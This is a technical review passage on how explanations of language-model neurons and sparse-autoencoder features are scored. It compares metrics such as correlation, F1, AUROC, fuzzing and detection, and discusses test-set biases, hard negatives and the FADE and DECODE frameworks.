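Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for this kind of error. They describe every metric as a comparison between the neuron's activation on each input and whether that input contains the concept in the explanation. In their introductory example, a neuron fires on pets, and the test set has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" gets perfect recall although it is too general, and "dog" gets perfect precision although it is too specific. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

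The two sanity checks apply the same idea to any neuron with a correct explanation. The missing labels test removes about half of the concept labels at random, as if the explanation were too specific. The extra labels test adds labels at random until about twice as many inputs have the label, as if the explanation were too general. A good metric's score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each metric to 0–1 and counted the neurons on which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell on over 90% of neurons in both tests, for real neurons from vision and language models and for idealised neurons that match a concept exactly.

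They also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and measured how consistently each metric ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0. The table gives the results for the real neurons and for this experiment.

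| Metric | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are extra | Passes both | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | yes | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no | 0.80 |
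| AUROC | 95% | 59% | no | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no | 0.67 |
| Pearson, top-and-random set | 88% | 60% | no | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | no | 0.09 |

Cosine similarity is the Pearson correlation computed without subtracting the averages, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the statistics researchers usually report for detection and fuzzing, both fail the extra labels test.

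In the formulas above, doubling the labels of a perfect explanation leaves h at 1 and raises w from 0 to π/(1 − π). Balanced accuracy then falls by π/(2(1 − π)), which is about 0.001 or less for any feature that fires in under 0.2% of inputs. F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 at every frequency. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in the idealised version of the extra labels test. Every metric except recall passes on neurons that activate on more than 10% of inputs, but on rarer neurons the drop in the failing metrics approaches zero.

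Many features in large dictionaries are below the 0.2% line. In the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionaries, 30% of features fire at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, so each is active in at most 0.064% of 32-token contexts (200 of 312,500).

Real explanations do not go wrong by adding random inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real superclasses of each concept and got essentially the same results. The sanity checks are only a minimum requirement, and the threshold of 0.001 treats a metric that falls slightly the same as one that falls a lot. In the ranking experiment, which is closer to how researchers use scores, balanced accuracy did only slightly worse than F1. Failing a sanity check therefore did not always make a metric much worse at ranking explanations that named quite different concepts. The top-and-random set caused a much larger loss, lowering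 the best metric in the table from 0.88 to 0.66.

### Top-and-random test sets

OpenAI's 2023 simulation study used two test sets. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the random-only set had five excerpts drawn uniformly at random, and the top-and-random set had five of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly plus five random ones.

The random-only set represents ordinary text but is far too small for rare features. Atkinson and Feucht note that random inputs make scoring difficult because neurons seldom activate. The chance that five random excerpts include at least one activating excerpt is 67% for a feature that fires in 20% of excerpts, 5% for one that fires in 1%, and 0.05% for one that fires in 1 in 10,000. If no excerpt activates the feature, the true activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined.

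The top-and-random set solves that problem by guaranteeing some activation, but it raises the base rate, especially for rare features. For a feature that fires in 20% of excerpts, about 60% of the set is activating, three times the natural share. For a feature that fires in 1 of 10,000 excerpts, about half of the set is activating, 5,000 times the natural share.

The broad and narrow explanations from the first calculation swap ranks when the test set is balanced. On ordinary text with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the correlations were 0.04 for the broad explanation and 0.47 for the narrow one. On a set where half the examples activate the feature, the same hit and false alarm rates give 0.90 and 0.65. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this effect is why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found fairly low F1 scores for explanations that had very high simulation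 scores in OpenAI's data.

Explanations that are too narrow can also do well on such a set. The five strongest excerpts often share a theme that the weaker ones lack, so an explanation that covers only that theme has a high hit rate on the test but a low one on the feature's other activations.

Researchers can oversample activating inputs without this bias if they correct for the oversampling afterwards. Importance sampling does this by weighting each input by the inverse of its known probability of selection. An activating input that was 5,000 times likelier to enter the test then counts for 1/5,000 as much. *Beyond Top Activations* found that importance sampling estimated the correlation about as accurately as uniform sampling with around 30 times fewer human ratings. The best version also needed an advance estimate, one that took little compute, of which inputs contain the concept. A version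 that used only the neuron's activations was worse but still much better than uniform sampling.

### Explanations written from the strongest activations

The explainer's examples can have the same bias as the scorer's. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 snippets the explainer sees, and scored the explanations on contexts from the whole range of activations. The table gives the median scores.

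| Source of the explainer's snippets | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating contexts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each activation quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling from the whole range of activations gives the best results on fuzzing and detection, and the strongest activations give the best result on embedding. These differences are small compared with the spread between features. The middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.69 to 0.87 for quantile sampling and from 0.64 to 0.83 for the strongest activations.

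The medians combine two opposite effects. Explanations written from the strongest activations are better than other explanations at rejecting non-activating contexts, but they lose accuracy faster as activations get weaker.

The choice of activations shown to the explainer can greatly change a single feature's scores, in either direction. One Gemma feature fires on "buffer". From its strongest activations, the explainer described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects, and the explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. From the whole range of activations, the explainer also included zones, cushions and words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The strongest activations apparently did not show that the feature responds to a string of letters as well as to an idea.

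Another feature fires on text about food. When the explainer worked from only the strongest activations, it described food, leftovers, and eating and serving, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Weak activations obscured the pattern when the explainer worked from the whole range. It then described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to guessing.

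The design of the test partly favours explanations drawn from the whole range. EleutherAI found the same advantage in GPT-2 dictionaries and noted that explanations should score higher when the explainer's examples come from the same distribution as the test. Sampling equally from each tenth measures the hit rate fairly if the tenths hold equal numbers of activating contexts. The distortion comes from balanced accuracy, which gives activating and non-activating contexts equal weight. For a feature that fires in 1 of 10,000 contexts, a rise of 0.0001 in the false alarm rate adds about as many wrong acceptances as there are activating contexts. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the strongest activations are better at rejecting non-activating contexts. At natural frequency, this could outweigh their weaker recall, but 100 non-activating contexts per feature are too few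 to check this for individual features.

### Random negatives and hard negatives

The false alarm rate also depends on which non-activating contexts the test uses. Suppose EleutherAI's "stop" feature, which fires on the word only after "don't" or "won't", is active in 1 of 10,000 contexts, and the word "stop" appears in 1 of 1,000. The explanation "the word stop" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, since nine out of ten contexts with the word do not activate the feature. A detection test with 100 random non-activating contexts has about a 9% chance of including one with "stop", so the explanation gets a perfect score in about 91% of tests.

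Paulo and colleagues conclude that random negatives cannot show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a certain context, because the negatives are unlikely to contain that token. A larger random sample would settle this, but the earlier cost calculation suggests it would be very expensive.

A hard negative is a non-activating context chosen to resemble the activating ones, such as "the bus stop on the corner" in this example. On these negatives, "the word stop" has a false alarm rate of 1 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The narrower "stop after don't" has no false alarms, and if "don't" precedes "stop" in 60% of the activating contexts, it scores (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. On random negatives it would also score 0.8, but "the word stop" would usually score 1.0. Replacing random negatives with hard ones therefore reverses the ranking of the two explanations.

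Researchers have proposed several sources of hard negatives:

- EleutherAI tried texts that activate neighbouring features, meaning those whose directions in the dictionary are most similar. Neighbours often fire in the same text, and its method did not fully account for this.
- EleutherAI also suggested replacing the activating word with a synonym that does not activate the feature, or keeping the word and letting a language model rewrite the text around it. These variants would show whether an explanation is wrong about the word or about the context.
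- Ma and colleagues (2025) proposed non-activating texts that are close in meaning to the activating ones, according to McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

Generation scoring, in which a model writes texts to fit the explanation, exposes the same weakness. EleutherAI tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 features this way, with ten texts each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. Some of those explanations probably omit a necessary part of the context, although a weak generator would produce the same result.

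A test made only of hard negatives can be too harsh. Let s be the share of non-activating contexts that resemble the activating ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary text is then

w = s × (rate on hard negatives) + (1 − s) × (rate on the rest)

In the "stop" example, s is 0.0009, nine times the base rate, so failure on the hard negatives is serious. If only one context in a million resembled the activating ones, an explanation that accepted every activating context and every hard negative, but nothing else, would still have a precision of 0.99 for a feature that fires in 1 of 10,000 contexts. Its balanced accuracy on hard negatives would be 0.5 in both cases, so converting a hard-negative score into a precision requires an estimate of s.

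### One explanation that fits many features

McCann raises the related problem that an explanation can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. He reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. There are only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covers 101 features in 18 layers. Notes beside some of these features add distinguishing details, such as that a feature fires in algebra or in scientific text, but the label omits them.

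McCann also measures the overlap in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits, and the label supplies 6.65 of them. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features (2^2.85 = 7.2).

These figures probably overstate the overlap in a typical dictionary. The sample pools two models and many layers, and two layers can each have a feature for the same concept, so their labels can overlap and still be correct. The labelled features are also concentrated on a few topics. Most of the fifteen most common labels concern singular and plural nouns or verbs. On the other hand, human experts wrote these labels, and McCann expects labels written by models to overlap even more, though he has not tested this.

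McCann proposes two corrections. The simpler one divides a feature's detection score by the number of features that have the same label, so features labelled "plural nouns" would lose 99% of their scores. This penalises only exact matches, and a model could avoid the penalty by rewording the label. The other, discrimination scoring, uses hard negatives, which are the eight neighbours that fire on the sets of texts most similar to the feature's own. It draws four pairs of texts for each neighbour. In each pair, one text activates only the feature and the other activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the feature's own text the higher probability. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann reports no results from running this procedure.

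He argues that existing detection scores cannot reveal the overlap, because two features with the same label and the same activations on the test set must get the same score. That is true, but features that share a label often fire on different texts, and then detection can penalise the label. Nearly every ordinary 32-token snippet contains a plural noun, so if a feature fires only in algebra, the label "plural nouns" would cause false alarms on most random negatives. Labels for rare subjects are the most likely to avoid this penalty. If two features fire on different kinds of legal text, "legal terms" can score well for both, because few random negatives mention the law.

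### Frequency filters and the choice of corpus

All these scores require enough activating contexts to test, and the intervention experiment by Paulo and colleagues excludes features that fire on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens. A filter of this kind removes about 30% of the features in the Gemma dictionaries with 131,000 features, but only about 10% in those with 16,000. Paulo and colleagues take this to mean that the larger dictionaries learned more features specific to their training data.

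Filtering out features can change which dictionary has the higher average score. The median fuzzing score is 0.76 for the larger dictionary and 0.73 for the smaller one. Suppose that these are averages over the features that survive the filter, which are 70% of the larger dictionary and 90% of the smaller one, and that, as a worst case, every excluded feature would score 0.5. The averages over all features would then be 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.68 for the larger dictionary and 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71 for the smaller one, which reverses the order. The excluded features may score much better than 0.5, but we can't tell from scores computed only on the surviving features.

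Which features a filter removes also depends on the text. On a corpus closer to the training data, the filter would remove only half as many features from the larger dictionary. The share of features that never fire drops from 15% to 5% when the passages are 1,024 tokens long, as in training, instead of 256. Among features that fire often enough to score, the median detection score was similar on both corpora, at 0.74 on the web corpus and 0.76 on the one closer to the training data. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the corpus determines which features a researcher can evaluate, and describe the resulting selection bias as small.

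### Dense features and intervention scores

Very dense features cause the opposite problem, because a test can run short of non-activating contexts. If a feature fires on 10% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it is active somewhere in 97% of 32-token contexts (1 − 0.9³² = 0.966). Real activations tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower. Even so, a detection test for such a feature mostly measures whether the few contexts where it is inactive can be identified, and an explanation of what activates it may not help much with that.

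Treating a feature as on or off also loses more information when the feature is dense. By the variance formula in the previous section, if the standard deviation of the non-zero activations equals their mean, a perfect on-off classifier accounts for 50% of the variance for a very sparse feature and 33% for one that fires on half of all tokens. To reduce this loss, some pipelines count only stronger activations, and EleutherAI sometimes marks only the tokens above a chosen share of a context's highest activation. But the threshold then has to be chosen, and Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to pick one that works for all neurons.

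Some dense features may have no theme to describe. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The direction arises from a few extremely large values that can be mostly independent of the input. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points reconstruct it with different sets of features. Delisle and Tan also cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who found pairs of dense features in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries that point in opposite directions along this same direction. If such a feature mainly helps to reconstruct a component present in most text, any explanation based on its inputs should get a low detection or simulation score. Delisle and Tan tested reconstruction and the effect of removing features, so their evidence about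 explanation scores is only indirect.

Intervention scoring compares steered text with clean text from the same prompts and uses no non-activating contexts, so frequency does not affect the scores through the base rate, but it could in other ways. Paulo and colleagues cut each 64-token prompt at the first token on which the feature fires. The cut falls on average around the tenth token for a feature that fires on 10% of tokens, and around the middle for a feature that fires once per prompt, so the dense feature's effect has to show in text that continues a much shorter prompt. The intervention also keeps the feature amplified for every generated token, which is closer to the normal behaviour of a dense feature than to that of a rare one.

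Paulo and colleagues did not measure whether these differences affect the score. They report intervention results by layer and intervention strength but not by density, and their filter removes the rarest features before the test.

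## Correlation studies: the same explanations under several scores

The invented "is" example shows that perfect scorers can disagree, but not how often real scores do. To measure this, Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for 800 explanations, each for a different feature of the 131,000-feature Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The features came from four layers, and each had the pipeline's usual test set of 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts. Llama 3.1 70B did the simulation, fuzzing and detection, its base version did the surprisal scoring, and a 400-million-parameter model produced the embeddings.

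### Token scores and context scores

The table gives the Spearman correlation for each pair of scores.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The Pearson correlations differ from these by at most 0.02, so a few extreme scores do not explain the pattern. If each pair of scores, suitably rescaled, follows a joint normal distribution, the rank correlation gives the probability that two randomly chosen explanations swap order from one score to the other. This probability is 22% between simulation and fuzzing, 35% between simulation and detection, and 45% between simulation and surprisal. It would be 50% for unrelated scores.

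Paulo and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each task tests. Simulation and fuzzing test whether an explanation identifies the active tokens, while detection, embedding and surprisal test whether it identifies the right contexts. They also say surprisal correlates least with the other scores, but their figures don't quite support this. Surprisal has the highest correlation in the table (0.79 with embedding), and simulation has the lowest average correlation (0.41, against 0.47 for surprisal).

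Fuzzing overlaps with both groups. The scorer judges tokens, but some of the contexts are non-activating, so it can often answer from the subject matter. If we hold the fuzzing score constant, the correlation between detection and simulation falls from 0.44 to about −0.24. Among explanations with similar fuzzing scores, then, those that do better on detection tend to do slightly worse on simulation.

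A formula in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* shows why detection has so little in common with simulation. It splits the simulation score into a part from within contexts and a part from differences between them:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within contexts, r_b is the correlation between the contexts' average activations, and η² is the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between those averages. η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Detection tests something close to r_b, which can contribute at most η to the simulation score.

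Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on one token in each 32-token activating context, and half the contexts are activating. Then η² is 1/63 and η is 0.13. A scorer that identified exactly which contexts activate the feature, but had no information about which token does, would get a simulation score of 0.13. If the feature fired on eight tokens per activating context, the limit would be 0.38. The simulation score for a feature that fires on single words therefore depends almost entirely on locating the word.

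A weak simulator could also lower the correlations. On a subset of 100 features, Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for simulation only.

| Correlation of simulation with | Llama simulates | Claude simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All four correlations rose with Claude as the simulator. If Llama's quirks had inflated the agreement between simulation and the other Llama-based scores, changing the simulator should have lowered it. The Llama correlations are lower on this subset than on the full 800, so Paulo and colleagues expect Claude would raise the full-sample figures too. But fuzzing's correlation with simulation still exceeds detection's by 0.37 with Claude and 0.38 with Llama, so the weakness of the simulator does not explain that gap.

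### Four features on which the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues examined four explanations that scored high on one test and low on another. The first three appeared earlier, in the account of how each score works.

| Feature | Explanation, shortened | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, feature 2 | Verbs that link a subject to additional information | Fuzzing 0.90 | Detection 0.43 |
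| Layer 8, feature 281 | Links containing query parameters | Fuzzing 0.97 | Simulation 0.19 |
| Layer 24, feature 8 | Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation 0.73 | Embedding 0.43 |
| Layer 16, feature 10 | Words that connect clauses or indicate movement | Embedding 0.74 | Simulation 0.04 |

The first is the Gemma feature that fires mostly on "is". The explanation and the scorer both contributed to its low detection score. The scorer accepted a non-activating sentence about preventing larger problems, which ends "is better in the long run". That "is" links a subject to additional information, so the scorer applied the explanation correctly. The explanation is at fault because it omits whatever separates this "is" from the ones that activate the feature. But the scorer also wrongly rejected "this is technically correct syntax", which fits the explanation equally well. The score of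 0.43 may be no worse than guessing. With 200 contexts, it is only about two standard errors below 0.5, and Paulo and colleagues chose the example for its low detection score.

For the links, the simulator had to predict which part of each address activated the feature, while the fuzzing scorer only had to recognise a link. If the simulator flagged all ten tokens of an address and the feature fired on one of them, the correlation would be only about 0.3, even with no mistakes elsewhere. Naming the active part in the explanation would have helped the simulator but could hardly have improved the fuzzing score.

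The low score for the feature that fires on "plus" is weak evidence about the quality of its explanation, because embedding scoring compares whole sentences and this feature depends on a single word.

For layer 16, feature 10, the embedding score is the misleading one. The explanation covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement or progression, which fits several words in almost any sentence. In a passage with the phrases "three months to close down" and "Everybody waited for Mr. Smith to speak", the feature fires within "to close down", but the simulator predicted activation on "waited" and the later "to". The embedding score was high because most of the activating sentences mention motion. A reader of this explanation would learn roughly what the texts are about but could not find the active words.

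These four cases illustrate causes of disagreement, but they can't show how common each cause is among the 800 explanations.

### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations against 700 contexts, with at least five contexts per explanation. Raters could call an explanation unrelated to the text, vaguely related to it, present in the text but incomplete, or a description of "the activation of the tokens". The average rating had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding.

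With 81 explanations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.73 for simulation, so the data do not show which of fuzzing, simulation and detection is closest to human judgement. All three are clearly closer than embedding and surprisal.

The wording of the question probably favors fuzzing. The top rating requires the explanation to describe the activation of the tokens, and a fuzzing scorer judges almost the same thing when it decides whether marked words fit an explanation. None of the four options covers whether the explanation would also fit text on which the feature is inactive. Such ratings therefore measure only recall, an objection that *Beyond Top Activations* raises to similar studies. "The word stop" could get the top rating on every context where EleutherAI's "stop" feature fires, although most uses of the word do not activate the feature.

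In *From Input to Output*, two interpretability researchers judged how plausible the explanations of 40 features were, without seeing each other's ratings or the automatic scores. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 and were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features. This shows that the question was clear enough for two specialists to answer similarly, but both could still have overlooked the same missing condition in an explanation.

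Other studies gave people the same task as a language model. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators acted as both explainer and scorer on 30 features of Gemma 2 2B, each making 450 predictions. GPT-5 mini matched the human answers 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human-derived and model-derived scores was only 0.74. Both can be true because each annotator made only about 15 predictions per feature. If the score is the share of correct answers, one different answer changes it by 0.07, which is enough to reorder features with close scores. The result supports using GPT-5 mini in place of a person for this task, but it does not show whether the task measures the right thing.

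*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used intruder detection, a test that needs no explanation. A person or a model looks at several contexts and picks out the one that does not belong. On 56 features, human accuracy at this test had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with a language model's accuracy, 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Much of the variation in fuzzing scores between features can therefore be predicted without an explanation, from how easily people see a common pattern in a feature's contexts.

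### What a correlation across features can show

This finding limits what we can conclude from the 800-explanation table. Each explanation there belongs to a different feature, and features with an obvious pattern tend to do well on every test. The correlations measure how similarly two scores rank explained features, but someone choosing an explanation or improving an explainer needs to know whether the scores would agree on the best of several explanations of the same feature, which the correlations don't measure.

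Two scores can correlate strongly over many features even if they rank the explanations of each feature in opposite orders. Suppose an easy feature has two explanations, which score 0.95 and 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.90 and 0.95 on detection. A hard feature also has two, which score 0.60 and 0.55 on fuzzing but 0.55 and 0.60 on detection. The correlation over all four explanations is 0.96, although the order is reversed within each feature. To test for this, researchers would have to write several explanations for each feature, subtract the feature's average on each test from its scores on that test, and correlate what is left.

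Noise also lowers the correlation between scores, so a low correlation may not mean that they measure different things. If two scores measured the same thing but only 60% of the variation in each were stable, their expected correlation would be 0.6. Van der Ben and colleagues found that much of the variation in single-feature scores isn't stable, so some of the disagreement in the table may come from which contexts were in the test set.

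Finally, a correlation doesn't reflect how high the scores are, so two tests can rank explanations identically while both give high scores to explanations that are far too broad. All five scores here are also input-based, so their agreement gives no evidence about a feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and intervention scores, though they computed the two scores for different explanations.

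### FADE: four measures for one explanation

Instead of asking how closely scores agree, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use the differences between them to diagnose what is wrong with an explanation. Their framework has four measures:

- Clarity tests whether a language model can use the explanation to write text that activates the feature. It compares activations on this text with activations on ordinary text.
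- Responsiveness uses natural text only. A language model rates about 500 samples as not expressing, partly expressing or clearly expressing the concept. The measure discards the partial cases and compares the feature's activations on the other two groups.
- Purity, which appeared earlier among the scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested, uses the same ratings but asks whether the strongest activations belong only to the concept.
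- Faithfulness tests the effect on output. The model continues 50 texts by 30 tokens each while the researchers multiply the feature's activation, or for an autoencoder feature its highest observed activation, by a factor between −50 and 50. A language model then judges whether each continuation expresses the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. An AUROC of 0.75 gives 0.5. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that is consistently less active on the concept also gets a high score. Faithfulness is

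(R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share for any factor. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in 40% at best, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33.

Puri and colleagues connect patterns of low values to particular faults.

| Low measures | Likely fault | Example |
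|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The explanation is close but omits a detail needed to write activating text | "Belt", for a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" |
| Clarity and purity | The feature responds to much besides the concept | A feature that responds strongly to "each" and also to many unrelated words |
| Purity | The feature is polysemantic and the explanation covers only its main concept | Feature 7657 |
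| Responsiveness and purity | The explanation is too broad | Feature 10647 |
| Faithfulness | Changing the feature doesn't make the model express the concept more often | Most neurons in their tests |

In the "belt" case, clarity adds hard negatives to what detection tests, because a model given only the word "belt" will mostly write about trousers or machinery. The natural samples seldom contain such text, so the explanation still does well on responsiveness and purity.

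The diagnoses aren't certain, since other faults can produce the same values. Some features had low responsiveness because the evaluation corpus lacked their concept. For example, preprocessing had removed line breaks from the corpus, so nothing in it could activate a feature for new lines.

Puri and colleagues tested about 1,000 features or neurons in each of several models and dictionaries. They also scored explanations of Llama 3.1 8B neurons that Choi and colleagues published in 2024, which came from an explainer fine-tuned on explanations with high simulation scores. The 10% of these explanations with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than the average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. One neuron's explanation listed names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". It had a simulation score of 0.77 but a purity near zero, because the neuron also fires on "is"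 in certain contexts and on some code. Puri and colleagues' own explanation, about the word "is", was also incomplete. It had much higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness.

The same happens to whole methods of writing explanations. Puri and colleagues compared four sources of explanations on a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. Two were Neuronpedia and their own explainer, which works from strongly activating text. The third, the word-frequency method, lists words that are common in a feature's activating text and rare elsewhere. The fourth, the promoted-token method, lists the ten tokens whose probability the feature's direction raises most.

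| Source of explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Word frequency | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Puri and colleagues' explainer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The promoted-token lists have the best faithfulness and the worst clarity. Every row covers the same features, so easy features can't cause this reversal, though they can inflate a correlation across features. Some improvements to the explainer also raised only the input-based measures. When Puri and colleagues added 20 worked examples to the explainer's prompt, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73, while faithfulness stayed at about 0.17. A larger explainer model did raise faithfulness, from 0.10 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.19 with a 70-billion-parameter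 one, but GPT-4o, which had the highest clarity, scored only 0.17.

With Puri and colleagues' explainer, clarity fell from 0.57 for a dictionary of 16,000 features to 0.46 for one of 65,000, and the other three measures also fell. Paulo and colleagues instead found higher fuzzing scores for the larger of their two dictionaries, though they used a different Gemma model and different dictionary sizes. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, so a slightly imprecise explanation fails more often. Clarity penalises such imprecision more than a test with random negatives does.

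Two limitations weaken the faithfulness measure as a check on the other scores. To save compute, Puri and colleagues ran it only where clarity and responsiveness were both at least 0.5. This excludes features whose explanations describe the output well but the input badly, the cases where input-based and output-based scores disagree most. The formula also takes the highest of several noisy shares, so if a concept appeared in 10% of continuations whatever the factor, chance alone would produce an average faithfulness of about 0.06. This effect is small for rare concepts, and the neurons in Gemma 2 2B averaged only 0.01, compared with 0.16 for dictionary features. Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether the altered continuations still made sense.

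### DECODE: sorting features by agreement

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat agreement as a sign of reliability. They borrow the idea from qualitative research, where several people code the same material independently and check whether their codes match. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained the same 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each explanation got fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, making nine scores per feature.

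To measure agreement among the explainers, the system splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A group's weight counts fully if all three explainers contributed to it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The agreement score is the sum of these counted weights divided by three. Suppose each explainer writes two phrases, so each phrase weighs 0.5. One group contains a phrase from each explainer and contributes 1.5. A second group contains phrases from two explainers, so it contributes half of its 1.0 weight, or 0.5. The last phrase matches nothing and contributes 0. The agreement score is (1.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67.

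Three interpretability researchers then sorted the features into five categories, using a visual interface that showed this evidence beside each feature's activating text. Each researcher assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Features per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The explanations match the pattern in the activating text | 8,403; 7,567; 7,319 |
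| Noisy activation | The activating text has no coherent pattern | 7,123; 7,369; 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70; 1,187; 820 |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic or tone | 731; 243; 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57; 18; 42 |

All three experts blamed most failures on the dictionary and few on the explainers, but their figures for missed syntax differ by a factor of 17. In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Both explanations are accurate, so no score for a single feature would catch the arbitrary boundary between the two.

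### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Kim and colleagues tested the labels against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, weighted equally. A baseline that used cutoffs on the automatic measures instead of human judgement scored 0.36, and the three experts scored 0.37 to 0.41. Despite these similar scores, the baseline and the experts made opposite errors. The baseline recognised 84% of the well-explained features but passed 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. The experts recognised only 55–75% of the well-explained features but 67–87% of the noisy ones.

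If well-explained and noisy features are equally common, as the experts' totals suggest, a feature that passes the baseline's cutoff has roughly a 59% chance of being well explained (84/(84 + 58)), up from 50% before the test. This estimate may be pessimistic. The experts mostly labelled ambiguous features that the system had selected for them, and typical features may be easier to judge. The baseline's cutoff was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives on each test, so a stricter cutoff might separate the two groups better. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference labels aren't independent ground truth.

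Agreement among the explainers is harder to assess, because the comparison covers whole labelling procedures rather than the agreement score alone. Individual cases are mixed. For one feature, explainers converged on "careful examination of records", but an expert who checked the activating text found several mismatches and rejected the explanation. For another, they converged on "missing". The expert found few examples at first and rejected it, then noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to well explained. Kim and colleagues regard this change as anchoring, because the expert had read the explainers' shared phrases before looking at the text. The explainers may also have been right and helped the expert see a real pattern.

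Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence that a feature has a clear pattern if they often agree when they are wrong. Suppose half of all features have a clear pattern, and the three explainers agree on 80% of those. If they agree on only 5% of the other features, agreement raises the chance that a feature has a clear pattern from 50% to 94%. If they agree on 40% of the others, it raises the chance to only 67%. Explainers are likely to make the same errors when they learned from similar text and see similar examples of a feature's activity. In Kim and colleagues' study, the explainers did at least receive their examples in different forms.

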